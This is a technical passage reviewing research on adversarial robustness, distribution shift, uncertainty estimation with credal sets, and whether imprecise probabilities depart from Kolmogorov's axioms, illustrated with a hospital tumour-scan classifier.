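A model that can't classify attacked inputs correctly might still flag them as doubtful. This is impossible in the original 10,000-feature example because altered tumour scans are statistically identical to healthy ones. The credal set has only one member, so its width is zero.

Measuring uncertainty can fail even when ignorance is the cause. In the modified example, with averages of 0.2, a Bayesian who has seen one labelled scan starts with a prior that gives each feature's average a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, which is about right. The Bayesian's probabilities are reliable on unaltered scans, but under the attack they typically favour the wrong diagnosis by odds of more than a trillion to one. The posterior includes all the uncertainty about the features, but the Bayesian has assumed that nobody altered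 the scan. The Bayesian could allow for attacks, but would then need to know what attackers can do.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a more general limit. Suppose a model accepts and correctly classifies an unaltered scan, and for every change of size up to ε it either gives the right answer or rejects the scan. One can turn this model into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

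1. Given a possibly altered scan, search everything within ε/2 of it for a scan that the model accepts.
2. Give the model's answer for that scan.

The search always succeeds, because the original scan is within ε/2 and the model accepts it. Any scan it finds is at most ε from the original, so the model's answer is right.

For example, if a detector protected 90% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of 8/255, a classifier could classify 90% correctly under changes of 4/255. The classifier relies on a search that would take far too long in practice, so detection may still be easier to compute. But it requires no extra training data, so a learner with enough information to detect attacks also has enough to classify correctly under attacks half as large. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors examined would imply classifiers far more robust than any known, which casts doubt on the detectors'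 reported results.

The argument applies to models that judge each input separately, unlike Rejectron, the abstaining algorithm described earlier, which examines a batch of test scans together.

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested earlier claims that Bayesian neural networks are inherently resistant to attacks. Even fairly simple attacks fooled these networks, including ones trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approximates the posterior closely. A poor approximation to the posterior is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for their vulnerability. Attacks also defeated detectors that use Bayesian uncertainty to spot adversarial examples. The paper traced some of the earlier claims to errors in test design.

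The evidence for random-set networks is weaker than it first appears. Manchingal and colleagues show that one such network is less confident in its mistakes than a standard network, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet-A, which they call an adversarial data set. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that researchers selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, not images altered to fool the model under test. This selection may have put the standard network at a disadvantage. Lower confidence in mistakes on these photographs is useful, but it is evidence about difficult natural images rather than deliberate attacks.

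*Epistemic Deep Learning* includes a test that applies the fast gradient sign method to MNIST digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.05, a fifth of the size that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used in 2014. This is a weak attack on an easy data set. To show that credal width can expose an attack, a test would have to let the attacker search for changes that produce a wrong answer while keeping the width small.

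## Do the alternatives work better on shifted data?

Most of the views described so far make predictions that experiments can test. If the mistake lies in minimising average loss, worst-case methods should beat ERM on data from new hospitals. If learners lack causal knowledge, methods that look for invariant relationships should also beat ERM. Supporters of credal sets mainly predict that their models will better recognise inputs unlike the training data. A rival explanation for recent progress is that models cope better with shift because developers train them on more varied data.

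Predicting correctly after a shift and noticing the shift are separate tasks. Manchingal and colleagues show two photographs that a standard network and a random-set network both misclassify. The standard network labelled a pelican a jeweller's loupe with 87% confidence and a pug a swing with 95%. The random-set network labelled the pelican a walking stick with 4% confidence and the pug an Arctic fox with 33%. Its low confidence would have warned a user to check the labels, but someone would still have had to identify the animals.

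### Accuracy in new domains

The best-known comparison of ERM with its rivals is by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used seven collections of images, each divided into domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. ERM simply pooled the training domains. The eight other methods included:

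- IRM, the causal method described earlier
- group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gives more weight to domains with larger errors
- CORAL and MMD, which push the network towards features that have similar distributions in every domain

Within each collection, every method used the same type of network and the same random alterations of the training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried each method with 20 random choices of settings, such as the step size in training. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks.

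In practice, we have no labelled data from the new domain, so it is unclear how to choose among the 20 settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules. The first picks the setting with the best accuracy on images held out from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the setting that does best on the omitted domains. The third uses labelled images from the test domain, which they do not consider a valid way to compare methods. The table gives average accuracy over all seven collections.

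| Method | Spare training images | One training domain left out | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. ERM also beat the best published averages on the four collections where the researchers made that comparison. On PACS, the collection with cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They suspect that a larger network, stronger alterations of the training images and careful tuning explain most of this.

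IRM's advantage over ERM on the coloured digits, where it originally did well, depended on how the settings were chosen. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. With settings chosen on held-out training images, they scored 51.8% and 52.0%. Colour predicts the label well in most of the training domains, so settings that rely on colour score better on held-out images from those domains.

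The comparison does not show that ERM copes well with shift, since ERM was right only 47.2% of the time on photographs of wild animals from new camera locations. It also trained on several domains, which a hospital with data from one site could not do. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether ERM's results are as good as possible or just as bad as every alternative. They also doubt that a network should be able to recognise cartoons after seeing only photographs, and suggest more realistic tests, such as medical images from different hospitals. The WILDS collection includes such a test, and Koh and colleagues found that existing methods for handling shift left large drops in accuracy there too.

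Later work has not overturned the result. *Domain Generalization Guided by Large-Scale Pre-Trained Priors* (2024) reports an average of 86.2% for ERM on PACS and between 84.0% and 86.7% for ten other methods. ERM's three runs ranged from 85.2% to 87.1%, so the lead of the best of the other methods is within the variation between runs. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which extends such comparisons to models that combine several types of data, still describes the ERM result as pivotal.

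A newer alternative, *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025), uses the order in which the training data arrived. It runs a betting strategy, like Skeptic's in game-theoretic probability, that makes money if the data are not i.i.d. It then trains the network to do its task using features on which the strategy cannot win. For example, if a robot learns to put objects in a bowl while the colour of the table changes slightly between batches of demonstrations, the strategy could win by betting on colour. The network therefore learns to ignore colour, and the robot can then cope with a table of a very different colour. Nobody has to sort the data into domains. But the method could discard useful information. If tumours became more common during data collection, any feature that reveals tumours would drift too. A second version, for changes in how each class looks, avoids this problem by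 comparing only inputs with the same label. The tests so far are numerical experiments and a simulated robot.

### Known subgroups

Group DRO does much better when the groups that matter are already in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues developed the neural-network version in 2019 and tested it on two image tasks and one language task in which small groups broke a common pattern. In one task, most waterbirds appeared against water and a few against land. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points while keeping average accuracy high.

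For group DRO to work, Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or penalise large weights more heavily than usual. Without these measures, a large network can fit every training image almost perfectly. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has no high-loss group to prioritise.

In the running example, a hospital that records the type of scanner could use group DRO to choose the classifier that does equally well on portable and other scans. This would not help with a new make of scanner, which belongs to none of the groups. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this harder case by treating each training domain as a group and testing on a new domain. Group DRO did slightly worse than ERM. Under the first selection rule, three quarters of the shortfall came from one collection, DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

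The type of shift also matters. In 2023 Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in P(y | x) were the most common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes such changes to missing variables. For example, a table might record patients' ages and blood pressure but not their medication, so patients with the same entries have different risks in two cities. In image tasks, most shifts are changes in P(x), because people usually agree on what a picture shows.

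This limits every method that has to work without labels from the new population. If the missing variable has changed, the old data may contain almost no information about the new relationship. The same problem may also help explain why Nastl and Hardt found no advantage for causal features in tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that methods designed for robustness could reduce the drop in accuracy between old and new data, but they also lowered accuracy on the old data. A smaller drop is not always an improvement, since a model that falls from 80% to 75% is still more accurate on both old and new data than one that scores 74% on both.

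### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs unlike the training data before relying on a prediction. Researchers often use it to judge measures of epistemic uncertainty because, as *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains, nobody knows the correct amount of uncertainty for a given image. In a typical test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 receives new CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with pictures from elsewhere, such as house numbers. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a random picture from elsewhere gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 photograph, so guessing would score 50%.

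Manchingal and colleagues compared their random-set network with several others. All were based on ResNet-50. The middle three columns give AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, and ImageNet against ImageNet-O, a set of difficult pictures of objects outside ImageNet's categories.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Scenes | ImageNet-O | Calibration error on CIFAR-10 |
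|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set network | 93.5% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 60.4% | 4.84% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 92.7% | 93.8% | 94.3% | 55.4% | 4.82% |
| Bayesian network (Laplace) | 90.0% | 88.1% | 82.2% | 41.1% | 5.85% |
| Bayesian network (function-space) | 80.3% | 80.6% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 5.21% |
| Standard network | 92.1% | 93.1% | 87.8% | 54.3% | 6.69% |

The random-set network also had the highest AUROC in two tests on handwritten digits. Manchingal and colleagues report that other models from the Epistemic AI programme, which predict credal sets or probability intervals, also beat ensembles and Bayesian networks at detection on CIFAR-10 and offer a better combination of accuracy and calibration.

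The comparison may favour the new method. The researchers trained all methods for the same number of rounds to treat them alike, and did not tune each one for its best performance, so they acknowledge that the scores may differ from those in the original papers. The function-space Bayesian network is a weak baseline, with 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ensemble is stronger, and the random-set network leads it by only about one point on house numbers.

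It is also unclear how much the sets contribute. The table reports the random-set network's uncertainty as the entropy of its pignistic probabilities, which are a single distribution rather than a set. The credal width, which is meant to express ignorance, averaged 0.007 on CIFAR-10 but 0.26 on house numbers and 0.59 on scenes. On ImageNet and ImageNet-O, however, it averaged 0.24 and 0.27, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 on each, so the two ranges largely overlap.

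Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 10 points, and the calibration error is the average over all groups. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble had a very slightly lower error than the random-set network, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that the random-set network had the lowest. On ImageNet the random-set network's error was more clearly lower, at 14.2% against 19.4%. These figures come from unshifted test images, so they do not show whether the confidence remains reliable after a shift.

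The random-set network's speed is an advantage over ensembles. Training it for 100 passes through the data took 113 minutes, compared with 85 for a standard network, 123 for a credal model and 427 for the ensemble. Once trained, it is as fast as the standard network, at 1.9 milliseconds per image. The paper reports 13 seconds per image for the ensemble, which is hard to accept because five networks should take about five times as long as one, as they did in training, or roughly 10 milliseconds. The 13 seconds probably reflects how the researchers ran the ensemble.

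### Whether the sets improve detection

The cleanest way to test whether using a set of probabilities helps is to keep the networks the same and change only how their predictions are combined. The credal wrapper does this by taking an ordinary ensemble or Bayesian neural network and recording the lowest and highest probability that its members give each class, instead of the average. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) reports better uncertainty estimates than the ordinary average, and lower calibration error on corrupted images, but the method needs more computation. Unlike the random-set figures, this is evidence about calibration under shift, though it comes from the Epistemic AI programme itself.

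In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr and colleagues (2025), a separate group in Munich, tested their own versions of the programme's credal wrapper and credal deep ensembles, whose networks predict a lower and an upper probability for each class. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and five other collections as the unfamiliar data, the wrapper's AUROC ranged from 89.0% to 95.7% and the credal deep ensemble's from 88.4% to 95.1%. This confirms that both methods can detect unfamiliar images, but the comparison includes neither an ordinary ensemble nor a random-set network. No independent group appears to have replicated the random-set results.

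The same experiments suggest that detecting unfamiliar images may not be a good test of how well a model represents epistemic uncertainty. CIFAR-10 photographs come with labels from many people, so Löhr and colleagues could check how often a model's predicted set of distributions contained the distribution of those labels. The credal deep ensemble's sets seldom did. Its loss function pushes the lower and upper probabilities together, which shrinks the sets almost to single points. The ensemble could still detect unfamiliar images because AUROC depends only on which images have wider sets, not on how wide the sets are.

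Their own method builds a set from networks that fit the training data to different degrees. When they included networks that fit less well, the sets became more likely to contain the true distribution, but AUROC on house numbers fell from 94.8% to 58.2%. The poorly fitting networks also disagreed about familiar images, so disagreement no longer indicated that an image was unfamiliar. A hospital that wants ranges likely to contain the true probability of each diagnosis may therefore need different settings from one that wants to detect unfamiliar images.

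Two later methods reduce the computation needed for detection. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, need only one trained network. They calculate how far one could raise or lower its probability for each class before the fit to the training data became implausibly poor. Sets from ensembles of about ten networks detected unfamiliar images slightly better, but the new method needs no extra training, so it also works on large models that are impractical to retrain. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) trains one network to imitate an ensemble and finds that it detects unfamiliar images at least about as well, but leaves matching the ensemble's calibration to future work. Methods that need less computation may matter more as models grow. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep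 learning* (2026), the members of an ensemble of very large networks can behave like far fewer separate models, so their predictions stop differing even where they have learned little.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 95% might flag 85% of unfamiliar scans and 10% of familiar ones. If 100 scans out of 10,000 are unfamiliar, it raises 85 correct alarms and 990 false ones.

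The tests also differ from the shift in the running example. House numbers are not among the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, but portable scans show the same diagnoses as other scans and are already in the training data. A rise in their share from 1% to 30% therefore gives a detector that checks one scan at a time nothing new to detect. Counting the portable scans among the first hundred would reveal the change.

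### Broader training data

In 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Its largest version correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs without using ImageNet's labelled training set, the same score as a standard network trained on that set. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the standard network 25.2%. None of the methods in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison improved on ERM by nearly as much.

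CLIP differs from the standard network in several ways, including its use of captions. In 2022, Fang and colleagues varied these differences separately and concluded that CLIP was robust mainly because its training images were more diverse. If so, CLIP's success does not depend on a new theory of uncertainty. Its developers still minimised an average loss, but over a much wider distribution.

CLIP may have done well on shifted data only because its training set contained similar images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023 by removing the training images that most resembled the test images and retraining the model. Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so close matches could not be the whole explanation. In 2024 they trained models on photographs alone, without drawings, paintings or other renditions, and a large part of the advantage on renditions disappeared.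 CLIP apparently needs examples of a style in its training data, but not close matches to the test images.

The same explanation applies to the benchmarks used to compare ERM with its rivals, since the networks usually start from a model already trained on a large collection of images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divided the test images by how well such a model already matched each one to its label. Recent methods did well on the well-matched images, but every method did poorly on the rest.

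*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to build a test that web-scale data had not already covered. The older test, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and similar damage to photographs, but many pictures on the web are already blurred or noisy. The new test uses six much stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of unrelated pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the new images are about 70 units from LAION, a large web collection, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

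Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. Average accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C, but this is weak evidence that scale fails on new distortions, because they deliberately made the strongest level of each distortion so severe that either people or a particular vision model could only guess. The comparison with people is more informative. People used to outperform models on older tests of this kind, but here the best models matched or beat the best human participants. The best models therefore have some ability to handle unfamiliar distortions that doesn't come from familiarity with blur and noise.

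More data seems to push the problem towards rarer cases instead of removing it. Udandarao and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's accuracy on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of how often the concept appeared in its training data. If ten times as many examples raise accuracy by five points, raising it by another five takes a hundred times the original number. Pooling data from many hospitals can supply that many examples for common scanners, but may not for a scanner used on one patient in a million. No existing collection includes images from a scanner that goes on sale next year.

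Collecting a wider range of images also cannot settle a disagreement about labels. If half of the hospitals call a type of small growth a tumour and the other half call it benign, the pooled data contain both labels for identical scans. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the disagreement, unless the model's input also specifies which hospital's definition to use.

### Accuracy on the line

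Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that, for many shifts, models' accuracy on the new data is closely correlated with their accuracy on the original data. When the two scores are suitably rescaled and plotted for many models, the points lie near a straight line, a pattern they named "accuracy on the line". Where the pattern holds, a developer can improve performance under shift just by improving ordinary accuracy, which would help to explain why well-tuned ERM is so hard to beat.

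The pattern held for re-collected photographs, satellite images and wildlife images. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for the tissue images in WILDS, which are closest to the running example. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* found a similar linear trend in tabular data.

Changing the training data can move a model off the line. CLIP does better on the re-collected ImageNet photographs than the trend from older models predicts. Li and colleagues also found that models with similar scores on ImageNet-C could have very different scores on LAION-C. The line therefore summarises how models with similar training data have behaved on particular shifts, and it may not hold for a new shift.

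The two classifiers in the running example do not follow this pattern. The one that is slightly more accurate at the first hospital is far less accurate at the second, so a buyer who relied on the pattern would choose the wrong one.

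## Do the failures reach the axioms, and what would leaving them cost?

ERM, robust optimisation and credal methods all use ordinary probability measures, so experiments that show which of them work at a new hospital cannot show that the axioms of probability are wrong. Whether the axioms are at fault depends partly on what one calls a probability and partly on what one would lose by replacing them.

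### The case for keeping the axioms

Kolmogorov's axioms do not require data to be i.i.d., so each hospital can have its own distribution. When the classifier's error rate rises from 0.5% to 15%, the false assumption is that the two hospitals share a distribution, which is not one of the axioms. Credal sets and causal spaces are also built from measures that obey the axioms.

*On the concept of Bernoulliness* (Vovk, 2018) recounts that Kolmogorov, Vovk's supervisor, worked on new foundations for the applications of probability but saw "no need whatsoever to change the established construction" of the mathematical theory. The new foundations defined random sequences without a probability measure. Under Kolmogorov's definition, a sequence of portable and ordinary scans is random if no other sequence with the same number of each needs a much longer computer program to print it. The earlier block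 sequence has 4,539 portable scans in its first 10,000. Most sequences with that many need a program of about 9,930 bits, but a far shorter one can print the blocks by doubling their length each time, so the sequence is not random.

In *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov’s Grundbegriffe*, Shafer and Vovk (2018) likewise treat the 1933 formalism and its connection to experience as separate contributions. The connection is still disputed. In *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov’s Grundbegriffe*, Vovk (2026) considers Kolmogorov's use of two links to experience, one through frequencies and one through very improbable events, among the most controversial features of the account.

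### The case against them

Upper and lower probabilities break the addition rule. If two events cannot happen together, the lower probability that one of them happens is at least the sum of their lower probabilities, and the upper probability is at most the sum of their upper probabilities, as *Coherent frequentism* (2009) sets out. For example, "portable" and "not portable" had lower probabilities of 1% and 70%, which add up to only 71%, although one of the two must be true. Someone who takes such bounds as the basic description of uncertainty gives up Kolmogorov's Axiom 5.

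This matters most if there is no single correct measure for the bounds to enclose. Doubts about such a measure predate the axioms. In 1854 the mathematician George Boole, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denied that the strength of an expectation is "capable of being referred to any numerical standard". In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) doubt that frequencies are always stable, and ask what evidence could support a precise betting rate on the proposition that 24 men in Bulgaria are standing on their heads right now.

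*Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (2024), by the same researchers, returns to data in which each item has its own distribution from a set. The set then describes the data rather than someone's ignorance of which distribution is true. But if the items are independent, their distributions determine one ordinary probability measure for the whole sequence, so the example still fits Kolmogorov's theory.

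No data can contradict the axioms of probability. Even a sequence whose frequencies never settle is consistent with them, because one can always define a measure that gives that exact sequence a probability of 1. Such a measure is useless for prediction, since nobody could write it down in advance. The stronger objection is that the measures the axioms allow may not help a learner.

Some critics drop an axiom. Walley's theory of betting prices needs no underlying probability space, and its probabilities need not satisfy Axiom 6, which concerns infinite sequences of events. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) still assume both in most of their work, because they find the mathematics more convenient and believe they lose little generality.

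### One quantity with several names

Much of the remaining dispute is about names. Finance, robust optimisation and imprecise probability all use the highest average loss over a set of distributions but call it different things.

| Field | The set | The highest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Robust optimisation | Ambiguity set | Worst-case risk |
| Imprecise probability | Credal set | Upper expectation, or upper prevision |
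| Finance | Risk envelope | Coherent risk measure |

In finance, a coherent risk measure R assigns a number to each uncertain loss, subject to four conditions:

1. Multiplying a loss by a positive number multiplies R by the same number.
2. R(X + Y) is at most R(X) + R(Y).
3. Adding a fixed amount to a loss adds that amount to R.
4. If loss X never exceeds loss Y, R(X) is at most R(Y).

Fröhlich and Williamson cite a 2003 theorem by Renato Pelessoni and Paolo Vicig that, for bounded losses, the R satisfying these conditions are exactly Walley's coherent upper previsions. Every such R is the highest average loss over some set of probabilities, and every non-empty set of probabilities defines such an R.

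If the share of portable scans can be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the running classifier's worst-case risk and its upper probability of error are both 15%, because they are the same sum. The two calculations agree for every classifier only if they use the same set of distributions. The earlier set, which let any event become 30 times as likely, also gave 15% for the running classifier but a different answer for the second classifier.

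The second condition explains why upper probabilities are not additive. For example, one insurance policy might pay a dollar if the next scan is portable, and another might pay a dollar if it is not. Their highest expected costs are 30 cents and 99 cents, which add up to $1.29. An insurer who sells both will pay out exactly one dollar, because the two worst cases cannot both occur. This is the benefit of diversification in finance, and few people would call it a departure from classical probability. A user of robust optimisation can therefore keep Kolmogorov's axioms while minimising a quantity that does not obey the addition rule.

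### What still differs

The sets can mean different things even if the arithmetic is the same. The hospital may not know the share of portable scans, in which case more data can narrow the range. The share may itself vary from day to day, in which case more data will only give a better estimate of how it varies. Or the staff may know the distribution exactly but want protection against bad days. Fröhlich and Williamson use the term "hallucinated ambiguity" for cases where a decision-maker deliberately adds a set of distributions to a problem that has only one.

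These approaches also update differently. Robust optimisation often fixes a model before use, with no rule for revising the set afterwards. Someone with a credal set usually applies Bayes' rule to every member, while infra-Bayesianism also keeps track of offsets. Fröhlich and Williamson show that, for a fixed loss function and under a condition that makes the best action unique, the forecaster with the best worst-case performance can use a single distribution, the member of the set under which the task is hardest. The forecaster applies Bayes' rule to that distribution alone, so the set affects the forecast only by determining which distribution is used.

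The most substantial difference is in how people should decide. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a drawn ball. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer the first urn. No single probability can justify this, because indifference between the colours means a probability of 50% for each, which gives a bet on either urn an expected value of $50. If the share of red balls in the second urn may be anything from 0 to 100%, the lowest expected win from that urn is $0, so someone who chooses by the worst case has a reason to prefer the first. A Bayesian can call the preference a mistake, but Fröhlich and Williamson respond that this claim needs an argument that does not already assume classical probability.

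### Whether an attacked region is an event

Adversarial risk raises a more technical problem for measure theory. A probability space assigns probabilities only to certain sets, called events. If features can take any real value, the events are usually the Borel sets, which one can build from boxes by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions.

Let A be the set of scans that a classifier labels "tumour". An attacker can get a healthy scan labelled "tumour" if the scan lies in Aᵋ, the set of points within a distance ε of A. To calculate adversarial risk, we need the probability of Aᵋ. But Aᵋ is a union of uncountably many shifted copies of A, one for each allowed change, and the axioms guarantee only that countable unions of events are events.

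*On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) points out that Aᵋ may therefore not be an event even if A is one. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) reports that Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog found, for every attack size and every number of features above one, a Borel set A for which Aᵋ is not Borel. If only Borel sets count as events, the adversarial risk of a classifier defined by such a set may be undefined.

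The repair is to allow more events. A set is universally measurable if, for every finite measure on the Borel sets, it differs from some Borel set only within a region of measure zero. These sets form a legitimate collection of events, and every probability measure on the Borel sets extends uniquely to them. Awasthi and colleagues prove that if A is universally measurable, so is Aᵋ. An earlier result required A to be Borel, which was too restrictive for their proofs because they enlarge and shrink the same region several times. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* extends the result from sets to loss functions, and *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses the same collection of events.

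Even when adversarial risk is well defined, a best classifier might not exist. Ordinary classification has one, which picks the more probable diagnosis for each scan separately. Under attack, the loss on a scan depends on the classifier's answers to all the scans within ε of it, so the diagnoses cannot be chosen separately. There could then be an endless series of better classifiers and no best one, just as 1/x² gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a best classifier exists if the scans of at least one class have a probability density, a condition they added in a corrected version of their paper.

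This difficulty is weak evidence against Kolmogorov's axioms. It arises within his theory, since the axioms leave open which sets count as events, and it seldom matters in practice. A digital image has finitely many pixels with finitely many values, so every set of images can be an event. Even with real-valued inputs, Aᵋ is a Borel set if the classifier compares a continuous network output with a threshold.

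### Scoring a range

A hospital can encourage a forecaster to be honest by using the squared error as a penalty. A forecaster who believes that a scan has a 25% chance of showing a tumour then minimises the expected penalty by reporting 25%. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no comparable real-valued score exists for forecasts that give a range of probabilities. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives a version of this result in which any score that never makes honesty a disadvantage must be the same for every forecast.

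Suppose an honest report must score at least as well as any other report under every probability in the forecaster's range. A forecaster who knows nothing has a range of 0–100%, which includes certainty of a tumour and certainty of no tumour, so reporting 0–100% must score at least as well as reporting 25%, whatever the diagnosis. But a forecaster who believes the probability is exactly 25% must not gain on average by reporting 0–100%, so that report cannot score higher for either diagnosis. The two reports must therefore score the same. The argument also applies to any other range that includes a probability strictly between 0 and 100%.

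Calibration alone is not enough to judge range forecasts. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls them calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 scans a 10–40% chance of showing a tumour, the forecasts are calibrated as long as 100 to 400 scans show one. A forecaster who always reports 0–100% is calibrated however many scans show a tumour.

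Singh and colleagues avoid the impossibility by involving the person who will use the forecast. If the hospital announces that it will replace a range with its midpoint, a forecaster who believes 10–40% does no worse by reporting 25%, so the hospital doesn't learn the range. Instead, the hospital can announce that it will pick a random point between the two ends after receiving the report. If it picks the upper end, a forecaster who reported 25% has an expected squared error 0.15², or 0.0225, higher than if they had reported the range. Averaged over all the points, the excess is 0.0075, so reporting the true range is the only best choice.

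But this works only if the forecaster evaluates the payment using the same random point, which is an extra assumption about how people with imprecise beliefs behave. The payment must also vary with small differences in probability. A payment based only on whether the hospital orders a biopsy would not work, because many different ranges lead to the same decision.

Fröhlich and Williamson answer that the quality of a range can be judged only relative to the data and a decision. Suppose the share of scans that show a tumour varies between 10% and 40% across hospitals. The single forecast with the smallest worst-case expected squared error is 40%. Suppose also that a doctor assigns a loss of 1 to an unnecessary biopsy and 2 to a missed tumour. A forecast of 40% would lead this doctor to order a biopsy, with an expected loss of 0.9 at a hospital where the true share is 10%. Given the whole range,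 a doctor who minimises the worst-case expected loss would not order one, and the expected loss would be at most 0.8 at any of the hospitals.

A forecast of 40% therefore suits only the first purpose, while the full range suits both. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for any constant forecast not equivalent to the true set, some loss function gives the true set a strictly lower worst-case loss. But for any single loss function, there are sets for which a precise forecast does just as well.

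They also find that good scores and calibration can conflict. They treat a forecaster as an insurer who covers the user's losses at a price based on the forecast and should break even in the long run. Using the forecast with the best worst-case score can make this price too low. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, proposes a different score that averages a penalty for wrongly endorsing bets and a penalty for failing to endorse good ones. A forecaster who reports 0–100% avoids wrongly endorsing bets but still incurs the penalty for failing to endorse good ones.

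### Ranges that widen after learning

New information can widen a range of probabilities no matter what the information turns out to be. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, known as dilation, in 1993. Suppose a trial tosses a fair coin to assign each patient to a drug or a placebo, so the chance that a patient is on the drug is exactly 50%. The staff put the chance that the patient's tumour has a certain mutation between 10% and 90%, and the mutation is independent of the coin toss.

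An assistant who has seen both results says only, "Either the patient is on the drug and has the mutation, or neither is true." By Bayes' rule, the chance that the patient is on the drug now equals the chance of the mutation, so it is between 10% and 90%. The range would be the same if the assistant had said that exactly one was true. So the staff know in advance that either message will replace their precise 50% with a wide range.

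This can make free information seem harmful. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the patient is on the drug. Before the message, the expected profit is 10 cents. Afterwards, the worst-case expected loss is 30 cents, so a cautious buyer would refuse the ticket. A buyer who foresees this would pay up to 10 cents not to hear the message. The statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian never has reason to pay to avoid free information.

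Supporters of ranges can reply that the message is hard to interpret without knowing how common the mutation is, so the wider range accurately describes what the staff know. The staff are also not certain to lose money, because although they might buy a ticket for 49 cents before the message, they would not sell it for less than 90 cents afterwards. They can also avoid the loss of profit by choosing a plan beforehand. The plan "buy the ticket whatever the assistant says" has an expected profit of 10 cents under every distribution in the set. Infra-Bayesian updating preserves such plans, but it makes the choice after one message depend on what would have happened after the other.

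### Undecided choices and the size of the set

Suppose a doctor knows only that the chance of a tumour is between 10% and 40%. At 40%, a biopsy has a lower expected loss than no biopsy (0.6 versus 0.8), but at 10% it has a higher one (0.9 versus 0.2), so the range alone does not determine the choice. A doctor who follows a worst-case rule would skip the biopsy, because the highest expected loss is 0.9 with it and 0.8 without it.

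Singh and colleagues compare the probabilities in a set to voters and the decision rule to a voting system. A fixed weighted average respects any unanimous preference, but it gives the same decisions as a single probability in the set, which they call a dictator. A doctor who always averages 10% and 40% acts exactly like a Bayesian who believes 25%, but still has a record of how uncertain the 25% was. If 10% and 40% would lead to different actions, another test may be worth its cost.

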